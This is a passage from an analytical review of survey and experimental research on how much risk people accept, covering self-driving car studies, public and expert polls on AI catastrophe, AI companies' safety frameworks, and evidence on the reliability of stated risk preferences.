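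People can also approve of the sacrifice and refuse to buy the car without contradicting themselves, since an acceptable act need not be a duty. An agency would overestimate how many people want to use the cars if it relied on moral approval, and underestimate how many want others to use them if it relied on reluctance to buy.

### More room for the fuller car

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked about ordinary traffic instead of a fatal crash. In a representative survey in Germany, 1,807 people saw a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and used a 99-step slider to move the car left or right. The chance of any collision was very small, but a collision would kill everyone involved. The total chance of a collision was lowest in the middle and rose as the car moved closer to either side.

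On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers and closer to the one with fewer. They accepted a higher chance of an accident to make any accident less deadly. People who imagined themselves inside the self-driving car positioned it much as others positioned an empty one, although leaving the middle made their own death more likely.

The sacrifice was modest for people inside the car. The published regression implies that they moved it about 8 of the 99 steps when the passengers went from one on each side to five on one side and one on the other. Most people probably understood that moving away from the middle increased their own risk. In a follow-up, 51 people placed the car where they thought their own risk was lowest, and their average position was exactly in the middle.

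Krügel and Uhl contrast this with the selfishness that Bonnefon's team found, and suggest that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain death. By analogy, they say we may be more willing to enter a burning building to save a child if we have some chance of getting out alive.

That may be right, but the two studies also asked different questions. The German participants said where the car should drive, but were not asked whether they would buy it. Bonnefon's participants were also willing to sacrifice themselves when asked what was moral, and became selfish only when asked what they would buy. The German answers therefore resemble the earlier moral answers, and the difference between certain death and risk may explain none of the contrast. To find out, researchers would have to ask people whether they would buy a car that slightly raises their own risk to protect a car carrying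 more people.

The survey also tested whether a general attitude to risk predicts how people distribute danger on the road. Participants said how much they would pay for a coin toss that could win them €100. Their average answer was €12.86, far below the expected winnings of €50, so most were very cautious. But their answers were unrelated to where they put the car. One imaginary bet is a noisy measure, so the survey could have missed a weak link. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people who take chances with their own money also treat other people's safety differently.

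Only 44 per cent of the 4,104 people who began the survey answered both comprehension questions correctly, and the researchers excluded the rest. The results represent Germans who understood the task, and they may think about risk differently from those who didn't. An agency faces an awkward choice about whether to exclude people who misunderstand a question about risk, because they will be exposed to the hazard too.

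The general pattern extends beyond Germany. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, surveyed almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar preferences. In every country, the vast majority did not simply minimise the chance of an accident.

### Four times safer or a hundred

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people how much risk they would accept in total, rather than how it should be distributed between road users. According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018), the participants lived in the Chinese city of Tianjin and rated risks on a four-step scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The scenarios gave the risk as deaths per kilometre driven or per head of population.

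The researchers varied the level of risk and, for each kind of car, fitted a curve relating the share of people who accepted a risk to the logarithm of that risk. They could then compare the risks at which human-driven and self-driving cars reached the same share of acceptance. By this measure, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents wanted self-driving cars to be much safer than that, with a risk about a hundred times lower than the current estimated risk of traffic.

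Suppose that traffic kills 1,000 people a year in a country. If self-driving cars replaced all other cars, they would meet the weaker standard with 200 to 250 deaths a year and the stricter one with about 10. A newspaper could report either figure as the limit the public demands. In the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers said the results came from a single survey and were "not conclusive".

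A car that cut the deaths to 500 would fail both standards, although it would save 500 lives a year. Anyone who diverts the trolley because fewer people will die has the same reason to accept that car. If most people would throw the switch but also want self-driving cars to be at least four times as safe, then a prediction based on their trolley answers would badly overestimate how readily they will accept a technology that saves lives overall.

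People can have good reasons for the higher standard. They may doubt the safety estimates for a new technology, or worry that the remaining deaths will be among different people, such as pedestrians instead of drivers. If they think a death is worse when software causes it, their view is harder to reconcile with counting lives. The percentages alone don't distinguish between these reasons.

### Telling rules apart from doing nothing

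Researchers can learn more about people's reasons by writing better dilemmas. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2026) describes a set of realistic dilemmas by Körner and Deutsch that separates respect for a rule from reluctance to act. Some of the dilemmas are based on historical events. Maier and colleagues later revised and adapted the set.

Some of these dilemmas have the usual structure. In others, the rule calls for action and counting the consequences favours doing nothing. In an invented example, a captain has promised never to abandon a crew member, and a sailor falls overboard in a storm. Turning back would keep the promise but probably sink the ship with five others aboard. Someone who follows the rule in both kinds of dilemma has to act in one and hold back in the other, so someone who refuses to act in both probably prefers inaction.

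Cheung and colleagues added six dilemmas that apply the idea behind the CNI dilemma about the infected student to a wider range of realistic cases. Following the rule requires action in three of them, and bringing about the better consequences requires action in the other three.

They also developed the Decision Process Scale, a questionnaire about how a person made one particular decision. Its 12 items, each answered from 0 to 100, measure reliance on rules, consequences, intuition and deliberation, with three items for each. For example, people rate how far they trusted a gut feeling and how important it was that the chosen action didn't violate any rules.

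In a reanalysis of data from 380 people, those who relied more on consequences tended to rely less on rules (a correlation of −0.50), but many used both. The results only partly fit Greene's dual-process theory. Reliance on consequences correlated with deliberation (0.68), as the theory predicts, but also with intuition (0.37). People who relied more on rules tended to rely less on intuition (−0.31), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rule-following comes mainly from gut reactions.

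Reliance on rules and reliance on consequences both strongly predicted what people chose in the dilemmas. People's general attitude to sacrificing some people for others, measured with items from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, did not reliably improve the prediction once the researchers included the new scale. The attitude may still influence choices by affecting how people decide, since it correlated at 0.35 with reliance on consequences and at −0.42 with reliance on rules. Controlling for how people decide would hide such an influence.

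The prediction is also less impressive than it sounds, because people filled in the scale after choosing. Someone who has just refused to break a rule is likely to report that rules mattered, even if she didn't think about them while deciding. So the scale is more useful for explaining an answer than for predicting it.

An agency could still learn something from the scale. Anna and Ben might both approve of a hazardous technology, Anna because she compared the deaths it would cause with those it would prevent, and Ben because he relied on a rule about consent. The scale would probably distinguish them, which would suggest that new casualty figures are more likely to change Anna's mind than Ben's. But it measures only how much someone relied on rules, so the agency would still have to ask Ben which rule he used.

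## How much AI risk people say they would accept

Few of the many public surveys on AI risk measure risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk a person or institution will accept for a given benefit. Many measure how likely people think a disaster is, or how worried they are about one. Others record whether people think somebody should build or use a particular system.

### Four questions about one system

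Suppose a region plans to let an AI system answer emergency calls and dispatch ambulances, and Anna takes a survey about the plan. She estimates how likely the system is to fail within ten years in a way that kills at least ten people, and rates how worried she is about this from 0 to 10. She also gives the highest chance of such a failure that she would accept in return for faster ambulances, and says whether the region should switch the system on. She answers the same questions again each time she learns something new.

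| What Anna has just learned | Estimated chance of failure | Worry | Highest acceptable chance | Switch it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | No |
| Engineers have fixed a fault | 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | No |
| The system saves far more lives than expected | 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 1 in 2,000 | Yes |
| A different system abroad has failed, with harrowing footage | 1 in 5,000 | 8 | 1 in 2,000 | Yes |
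| The developer has been selling recordings of calls | 1 in 5,000 | 8 | 1 in 2,000 | No |

Anna's answers are all reasonable, but each changes at a different point. Her worry quadruples without changing her decision, and her final refusal is unrelated to the chance of failure. An agency that asked only the last question would record "no" in both the first and last rows, even though a safer system would satisfy her only in the first.

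Real polls show similar gaps. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* reported that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. That figure measures worry. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to a decision.

The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico about AI risk and policy, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Seventeen per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk of this and 26 per cent a moderate one. Forty-eight per cent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, so at least 15 per cent of the sample saw a moderate or greater risk that AI would destroy humanity but did not choose a pause.

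The poll included no question about how much risk people would accept, so we can't conclude that these people tolerate that risk. Some may think a pause would fail because other countries would carry on, and some may call a one-in-a-million chance "moderate".

### As safe as a passenger jet

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which the University of Queensland ran in 2025 with 933 Australians, comes closer to measuring tolerance. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94 per cent expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. "Expect" must mean "demand" here, since only 23 per cent trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. The article doesn't give the question's wording, so it is unclear which AI systems respondents had in mind, or whether the question mentioned any drawbacks of making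 them that safe.

Noetel contrasts this demand with forecasts of catastrophe. Flying kills about 150 people a year, and he puts the risk from AI at 4,000 times that level or more according to expert forecasters, and 30,000 times according to AI experts. He does not show the calculation, but the ratio seems to compare expected deaths per year, because he likens the lower figure to five Dreamliners crashing every day. Multiplying 150 deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000 a year, or about 1,640 a day, which is about 330 people on each plane.

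The 600,000 probably comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which experts and practised forecasters estimated the chances of various disasters by 2100. The forecasters gave a 2.13 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, including a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction. A catastrophe was defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. With a world population of 8 billion, extinction contributes about 30 million expected deaths (0.0038 × 8 billion). If lesser catastrophes kill exactly a tenth of humanity, they contribute another 14 million (0.0175 × 800 million). Spread over 75 years, the 44 million deaths come to roughly 590,000 a year, or 3,900 times the toll from flying. The same calculation with the AI experts' estimates, 12 per cent for catastrophe and 3 per cent for extinction, gives about 28,000 times the toll from flying.

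The arithmetic is correct, but the picture of daily crashes is misleading. Planes crash from time to time and kill fairly few people in most years, whereas the forecasters gave AI about a 98 per cent chance of causing no catastrophe this century and a small chance of killing hundreds of millions of people or more. This difference matters to an ex post contractualist or someone who particularly fears shared disasters, though not to someone who counts only expected deaths.

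The size of the gap also depends on the unit. Noetel gives the risk of dying on a flight as 1 in 30 million. Dividing the forecasters' 2 per cent by that number instead makes AI look 600,000 times as dangerous as flying. Neither ratio is obviously right, because nobody has settled what the AI equivalent of a flight is. It could be one conversation with a chatbot, one new model, or a year of living in a world with AI.

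Two other SARA questions are better measures of tolerance, because they state the size of the risk. About half of respondents would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would still support a delay of 50 years.

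The first of these gives an upper limit on the risk some people would tolerate, at least for that benefit. The second shows how many years people would wait for safer AI. Someone who would wait ten years for the risk to fall to 0.5 per cent has not agreed to accept that risk, and might want to wait longer.

The answers also suggest that people didn't understand the aviation standard as a limit on expected deaths. Since 94 per cent wanted AI to be as safe as flying and only about half refused the 1 per cent risk, at least 44 per cent or so wanted that standard but didn't refuse the risk. If "catastrophe" means the death of a tenth of humanity, a 1 per cent chance of it means 8 million expected deaths, more than flying would cause in 50,000 years. Perhaps these respondents were thinking of everyday products when they answered the aviation question. They may also be willing to relax the standard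 for an enormous benefit, as Anna did when the ambulance system turned out to save more lives.

### What experts' numbers leave out

Surveys of AI experts also rarely ask how much danger is acceptable. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 respondents by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In that survey, 77 per cent prioritised designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23 per cent preferred directly pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks.

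This finding is about priorities. A researcher who would accept a 5 per cent chance of disaster and one who would accept one in a billion can both choose the first option, because each decides what "acceptable" means. Some may have chosen it for reasons other than safety, since 76 per cent of respondents also thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

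O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. When asked for their single greatest worry about AI, only 3 per cent named a threat to humanity's existence, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation. But these answers don't measure how likely the researchers think each danger is, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may still worry more about the fake videos she sees every week.

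*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. In it, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm between late 2025 and late 2030, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts put this chance at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the risks. Among the five most severe risks, the highest published estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. Even with what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, the experts' estimates stayed above 10 per cent for five risks and above 5 per cent for all 24.

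The 10 per cent mark is a reference level for comparing the risks, "not an objective threshold", according to a footnote, so it doesn't show where experts think a risk becomes unacceptable. Two experts who both estimate a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe can disagree completely about what to do if one thinks AI will bring huge benefits and the other thinks we can get most of those benefits more safely.

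The definition of catastrophe is another obstacle because it puts a million deaths on the same level as a loss of $100 billion. That implies $100,000 per death, whereas American regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm at each level may not be equivalent. Someone might accept a 10 per cent chance of the financial loss but refuse a 0.1 per cent chance of the deaths, so no single limit on "catastrophe" could describe her tolerance.

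We can't simply compare these estimates with the SARA answers, either. Comparing an estimated risk with the risk people would accept is the right approach, but it works only if both groups had the same sort of catastrophe and the same period in mind. Most people probably don't picture a $100 billion loss when they hear the word "catastrophe". If both groups did mean the same thing, the experts' estimates of up to 21.5 per cent, set against the 1 per cent risk the Australians considered, would suggest that the danger is far beyond what half the public would accept.

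### Teachers, telemarketers and food swaps

Other researchers have asked whether particular uses of AI are acceptable, without stating any probabilities. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people about ten imagined systems. About half the participants considered AI in five jobs, and the rest considered five health applications, from medical advice to an app that suggests healthier food. For each system, they said whether "a technology like this" should be developed and whether they would use it.

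The paper reports average scores, which convert into the following percentages.

| AI system | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition planner | 93% | 85% |
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Medical adviser | 67% | 62% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |

Slightly more people would use an AI teacher than would let somebody develop one, but more would let somebody develop an AI telemarketer than would use its services. Bonnefon's surveys about cars also showed that people can approve of a product without wanting it for themselves.

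Participants also explained their answers and said what would change their minds. The researchers used an AI model to sort the explanations into cost-benefit reasoning (about results such as saving time) and rule-based reasoning (about whether an act is right or wrong in itself). They checked the model's classifications against 100 responses that people had classified. Cost-benefit reasoning appeared in more than 90 per cent of explanations for the IT specialist and the nutrition planner. Rule-based reasoning was most common for the teacher (30 per cent) and the lawyer (22 per cent), the two systems participants were least willing to see developed.

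Participants explained their answers after giving them, so the rules they cited may be justifications for rejecting AI rather than causes, as with the Decision Process Scale. Mun and colleagues suggest another possibility, that society has few established rules in favour of AI, so anyone who reasons from rules is likely to oppose it.

The distinction matters for measuring tolerance because people who reason from rules may have no acceptable failure rate to report. One participant would turn against the medical adviser if it often failed to diagnose people correctly. Researchers could ask that person what failure rate is acceptable. Another participant thought that in an elementary school "a human touch is 100% necessary". Researchers who asked this person how many mistakes an AI teacher may make would probably record a tolerance of zero, even though the objection isn't about mistakes.

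*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covered far more uses. The researchers drew up 100 applications, such as letting AI decide criminal sentences or having a romantic relationship with a robot, and 589 Americans each considered 12 of them. For each application, participants ticked whether it was risky, created benefit, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability, and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

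The five qualities predicted an application's average acceptability very accurately, even when the researchers fitted their model without that application. This might be because people who dislike an application attribute every bad quality to it. To test this, the researchers scored each application's qualities separately among people who accepted it and people who rejected it, then averaged the two scores so that the relative sizes of the groups could not affect the result. These averages still predicted acceptability well.

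Differences between the applications explained only 37 per cent of the variation in individual ratings, though. The rest came from differences between people, or from noise. The results are therefore a good guide to which uses of AI will meet resistance, but less so to who will resist.

Risk is only part of what people respond to. They may accept one system and reject another with the same benefits and the same chance of killing someone, because nobody would be answerable for the second system's mistakes. In an earlier German study that Eriksson and colleagues cite, perceived benefits shaped people's overall evaluations of AI more strongly than perceived risks did. And when a participant ticks a box marked "risky", we don't learn how much risk she saw or how much she would have accepted.

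None of these studies used sacrificial dilemmas, and no published study seems to have given the same people both sacrificial dilemmas and questions about whether to deploy AI. So there is no direct evidence on whether people who would divert the trolley are more likely than others to accept risks from AI.

Mun's study comes closest to testing whether dilemma answers predict how much AI risk people accept, because its questionnaire included items from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. But these items measure general attitudes to harm and impartiality, and the paper's main findings are not about them. The sample of 197 people was also small for this purpose. A study of that size has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and most measured links between dilemma answers and real choices are weaker.

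### Who sets the limit now

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems largely decide how much risk from those systems is acceptable. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. These frameworks rely heavily on capability thresholds. A company tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards if it can.

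A capability threshold doesn't set a limit on the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Suppose two companies have the same threshold for biological weapons, and 1,000 people try to misuse each company's model. One company's safeguards stop 90 per cent of attempts, so 100 succeed. The other's stop 99.99 per cent, so the expected number of successes is 0.1. Both companies can truthfully say they followed their frameworks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) identifies the use of capability thresholds in place of criteria for acceptable risk as an unsolved problem.

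*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median framework scored 18 per cent overall. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance. The companies used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without a way to measure them, and none expressed its tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. At least one company scored zero for consulting the public.

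These scores are based on what the companies wrote, and a company may be more careful in practice than on paper. But as Stelling and colleagues point out, a developer that never states its risk tolerance still has one, which is whatever risk its safeguards leave. Outsiders can't easily criticise an unwritten limit or notice when it gets weaker.

Several companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what competitors' models or other tools already make possible. This is sensible for a single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. But over many decisions, this approach can allow the total risk to grow without limit. If each release raises the existing risk by 10%, and everyone considers that increase too small to matter, the risk will be about 2.6 times as high after ten releases (1.1¹⁰).

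California and New York have passed laws that define catastrophic AI risks but don't set an acceptable probability for them. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to address these risks. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the laws define them as risks of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A survey could use that definition to ask people and companies about the same event.

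*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes limits on the expected harm from people misusing AI. Analysts would describe the main ways an attack could happen, estimate the harm with and without AI, and work out which test scores would mean that the difference exceeds the limit. This would make companies comparable, but it also involves a moral choice, because the method treats risks with the same expected deaths alike. For example, a 1 in 100 chance of killing 60 people and a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 6 million both mean 0.6 expected deaths. Participants in the missile experiments also mostly treated such risks alike, though the largest disaster they considered was much smaller.

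Ziosi and her co-authors contrast the practice in AI with nuclear regulation. British nuclear regulators set numerical limits on the risk to each person. For someone living outside a nuclear site, the upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death from accidents each year, and the target is 1 in a million. Such limits work well enough for a power station because it endangers mainly its neighbours. If an AI system exposed all 8 billion people in the world to a yearly risk of 1 in a million, it would meet the stricter standard and still be expected to kill 8,000 people a year, more than 50 times as many as flying does.

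Most Americans support taking the decision away from the companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent favoured independent safety standards for AI companies, though this doesn't show how strict they want the standards to be. Some proposals have already drawn on outside advice. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) followed a roundtable in Berkeley and an online workshop with people from universities, industry, civil society and government. The participants did not necessarily endorse the recommendations, and most were specialists, so their views don't show what the public thinks.

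*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on how often high-risk AI systems may fail. It argues that engineers can test whether a system meets a limit but have no special authority to choose one, and that no major jurisdiction has yet chosen one. Its examples of how to set a limit are less democratic than its proposal. For instance, experts set the aviation standard of one in a billion by consensus, and passengers had little say.

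A panel of ordinary citizens would also need to decide what to limit before it could pick a number. Anna might set a maximum risk for each person, Ben might refuse any risk to people who haven't consented, and Clara might care only about the expected number of deaths. If all three could give only an "acceptable probability of catastrophe", Ben couldn't express his view, and Anna and Clara might give the same figure but disagree about which systems meet it.

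## How far stated tolerance of AI risk can be trusted

A citizens' panel could agree on what to limit and still set the limit at a bad level, because its members may not know how much risk they would accept if the decision were real. Economists and psychologists have tested for decades whether people know this about themselves. Most of their evidence comes from people risking their own money or health, so it is only an indirect guide to how much risk people would accept from AI.

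### Imaginary prizes and real ones

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 people, mostly students, ten choices between a safer gamble and a riskier one. The safer gamble paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, each gamble had a 10 per cent chance of paying its higher prize. That chance rose by 10 percentage points with each choice, until the higher prize was certain.

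Someone who cares only about average winnings would pick the safer gamble four times and then switch to the riskier one. The safer gamble is worth more on average when the chance of the higher prize is 40 per cent ($1.76 against $1.60), but less when it is 50 per cent ($1.80 against about $1.98). Choosing the safer gamble more than four times is a sign of caution. With these small cash prizes, participants chose it about five times on average.

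The researchers then multiplied the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. The table shows the average number of safe choices among people who faced the larger prizes both hypothetically and for real money.

| Size of prizes | People | Hypothetical | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 93 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 times | 19 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Larger imaginary prizes made little difference, but larger real prizes made people much more cautious. With the largest prizes, the safer gamble paid at least $144 and the riskier one could pay as little as $9. Six of the 18 people took the riskier gamble only when its top prize of $346.50 was certain.

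Economists call a systematic difference like this hypothetical bias. Here the difference was mostly in one direction. Of the 93 people in the first row, 44 were more cautious with real money, 42 were equally cautious and 7 were less cautious. They all answered the hypothetical question first, but there was no sign in sessions that used only one version of the question that the order explained the gap.

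If the same bias applies to AI, people will say they accept more risk than they would. But this bias doesn't always appear. In Honduras, Nigeria and Spain, people who took a short version of the same test made similar choices whether or not they were playing for money. Holt and Laury's participants also couldn't lose anything, since even the worst result was a small prize, whereas a question about an AI catastrophe is mainly about losses.

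### Thirty-nine measures of one trait

An agency might hope to avoid this problem by measuring people's general attitude to risk. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, tested whether such an attitude exists. In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spent a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questionnaires, with questions such as whether the person generally takes or avoids risks. Others were gambles and games, mostly for money. The rest were questions about risky habits, such as how much the person smoked.

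*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later combined data on more than 350 measures from long-running surveys with several hundred thousand respondents. The table gives the average correlations from both studies.

| Measures compared | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires with each other | 0.20 | 0.41 |
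| Risky habits with each other | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Gambles and games with each other | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Questionnaires with gambles and games | 0.06 | About 0.1 or less |

When Swiss and German participants were ranked by how much risk they took in six of the games they played for money, the correlations between their rankings ranged from only 0.06 to 0.34. Someone who takes more risks than most people in one game may therefore be unusually careful in another. The overall level of risk-taking also varied widely between games. In a card game, 79 per cent of participants took more risk than a player who only maximises average winnings would, but nobody did when inflating a virtual balloon that might burst.

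Measurement error explains only part of the weak link between the questionnaires and the gambles and games. When 109 of the participants repeated the measures six months later, their two sets of answers correlated at 0.68 on average for the questionnaires and 0.46 for the gambles and games. With those reliabilities, the attenuation formula implies that a true correlation of 0.11 would be observed as about 0.06, so even perfect measures would probably have shown only a weak link. Frey and colleagues corrected the individual correlations for error and still found a clear gap between questionnaires and games.

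They did find a general attitude to risk, calculated from what the measures had in common, and people's scores on it were stable over the six months (a correlation of 0.85). It accounted for a fair amount of the variation in many questionnaires and risky habits, but almost none in the gambles and games. The questionnaires also correlated better with risky habits (0.13) than the gambles and games did (0.03). Choices made for real money therefore don't always predict how people behave in their lives better than their descriptions of themselves do.

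An agency should be careful about substituting one measure of risk tolerance for another. A person's choices in a lottery, or her readiness to go white-water rafting, are weak evidence of which risks from AI she would accept, and neither puts strangers in danger.

### Deciding for someone else

Anyone who answers a survey about AI risk is partly answering for other people. Polman and Wu's meta-analysis, *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), found that people took slightly more risk for others than for themselves, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. At that difference, a randomly chosen person deciding for someone else would take more risk than one deciding for herself about 53 per cent of the time.

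Other reviews reached different conclusions. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others*, by Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others, though the type of decision and its wording mattered. Pavel Atanasov's review of 18 studies with 4,784 participants, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), found that people were 0.15 standard deviations more cautious for others. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations when the choice involved possible losses, and not reliable when it involved only gains.

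How much risk people accept seems to depend more on the type of decision than on whether they are deciding for themselves. In *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, participants chose more cautiously for a friend than for themselves when physical safety was at stake, but more boldly in romantic relationships. The researchers attribute this to people choosing for others what society values, which is caution about safety and boldness in love. If so, people may be more careful with others' lives than with their own when they answer questions about dangerous AI.

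But the effect may not extend to professionals. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, gave 1,337 Norwegians hypothetical choices, most of which reflected their own work. For example, financial advisers chose between pension investments, and hospital leaders chose between plans for dealing with layoffs. Participants were not consistently bolder or more cautious for a client or colleague than for themselves. The first three experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 0.36 standard deviations or more, so they might have missed smaller ones. Mayiwar notes that the Polman and Wu review included differences of 0.66 to 0.78 in similar high-stakes scenarios.

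None of this research is really about imposing risk on others for one's own benefit. A financial adviser who picks a risky fund for a client gives the client both the possible gain and the possible loss, but a person who approves an AI system may get cheaper services while someone else bears the danger. So evidence on how people choose for a friend can't show how they would divide benefits and dangers between strangers.

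### What is different about AI

Several features of AI risk could make people's answers unreliable. Some would shift the average answer, some would distort who appears more tolerant than whom, and some would do both.

No respondent's answer decides whether a company deploys a system. Even if a government promised to follow the survey, each person would be one of thousands and would have little reason to think hard. Careless answers could scramble the ranking. The lack of consequences could also shift the average, but nobody knows in which direction. The evidence here comes from other kinds of decisions, where real money made Holt and Laury's participants more cautious, the real mice made students more willing to act, and the real meals made people less willing.

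Respondents with little at stake might also give the answer they think the researchers want. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, tested this with a moral dilemma. Their 752 American participants imagined being a vet who infects animals with deadly diseases to find cures that will probably save more animals, and had to decide whether to quit. One group read that the researchers expected people to be more likely to quit, another read the opposite, and a third read neither.

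The hints clearly changed what participants thought the researchers expected. In the first group, 85 per cent thought the researchers expected most people to quit, compared with 32 per cent in the second. But the share who actually quit was similar in all three groups, at 58 per cent in the first, 53 per cent in the second and 55 per cent in the third, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

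When the researchers combined this experiment with two others, for a total of 2,252 participants, a hint in favour of a response changed it by an estimated 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.13. An effect at the top of that range would raise a 55 per cent share to about 61 per cent, so large distortions are unlikely but small ones remain possible.

This is reassuring for online surveys, but less so for panels that meet in person. Woodley and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of mostly face-to-face experiments in which hints had a larger effect, about 0.21 standard deviations. A panel member who has spent three weekends with the organisers may also care more about their approval than an anonymous online worker does.

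A second difficulty is that an AI catastrophe has no precedent. Frey and colleagues suggest that people give stable answers to questionnaires because they recall similar episodes from their own lives. For example, someone who says she avoids risks at work can remember turning down a job. People have no such memories to draw on when asked about AI killing a tenth of humanity, so they may have to make up their answers on the spot.

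There is some direct evidence that views about AI catastrophe are easy to change, though it concerns how likely people think a catastrophe is. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a one-hour event at Harvard. Soares, who heads an organisation that warns of extinction from AI, gave a short talk and then answered questions from Kestin, a physicist, who also raised counterarguments.

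Of the 89 people who answered the same questions before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and six lowered it. The average estimate rose from about 51 to 57 per cent. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

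The event therefore changed both the average and the ranking, because newcomers moved more than people who already knew the arguments. However, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker helped run the survey. The survey also had no question about how much risk people would accept, so the conclusion that tolerance is equally easy to change is an inference from answers to other questions.

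Thirdly, respondents may gain or lose from the technology themselves. A translator who expects AI to take her job and a patient who hopes it will find a cure might report very different limits, even if they care equally about everyone else's safety. These personal stakes make the ranking unreliable if the agency is trying to measure concern for others. They also shift the average if a question mentions a benefit to respondents, such as the 20 extra years of life in the Australian survey.

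The evidence that personal gain changes behaviour is strong, but it comes from the experiments with shocks and tuberculosis patients rather than from studies of AI risk. However, a detailed imaginary version of the shock experiment produced much the same average as the real one.

Finally, small probabilities are hard to judge. The lowest chance in Holt and Laury's gambles was 10 per cent, whereas a question about AI might involve 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that people generally respond less to changes in probability than someone calculating expected values would.

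Suppose Anna's concern about a rare disaster grows with the 0.6 power of its probability. If an engineer cuts the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, her concern falls only about fourfold (10^0.6 ≈ 4), so she will give him too little credit for a tenfold reduction. She may also pick a limit on acceptable risk from the middle of whatever range the survey offers, because 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 both seem small to her.

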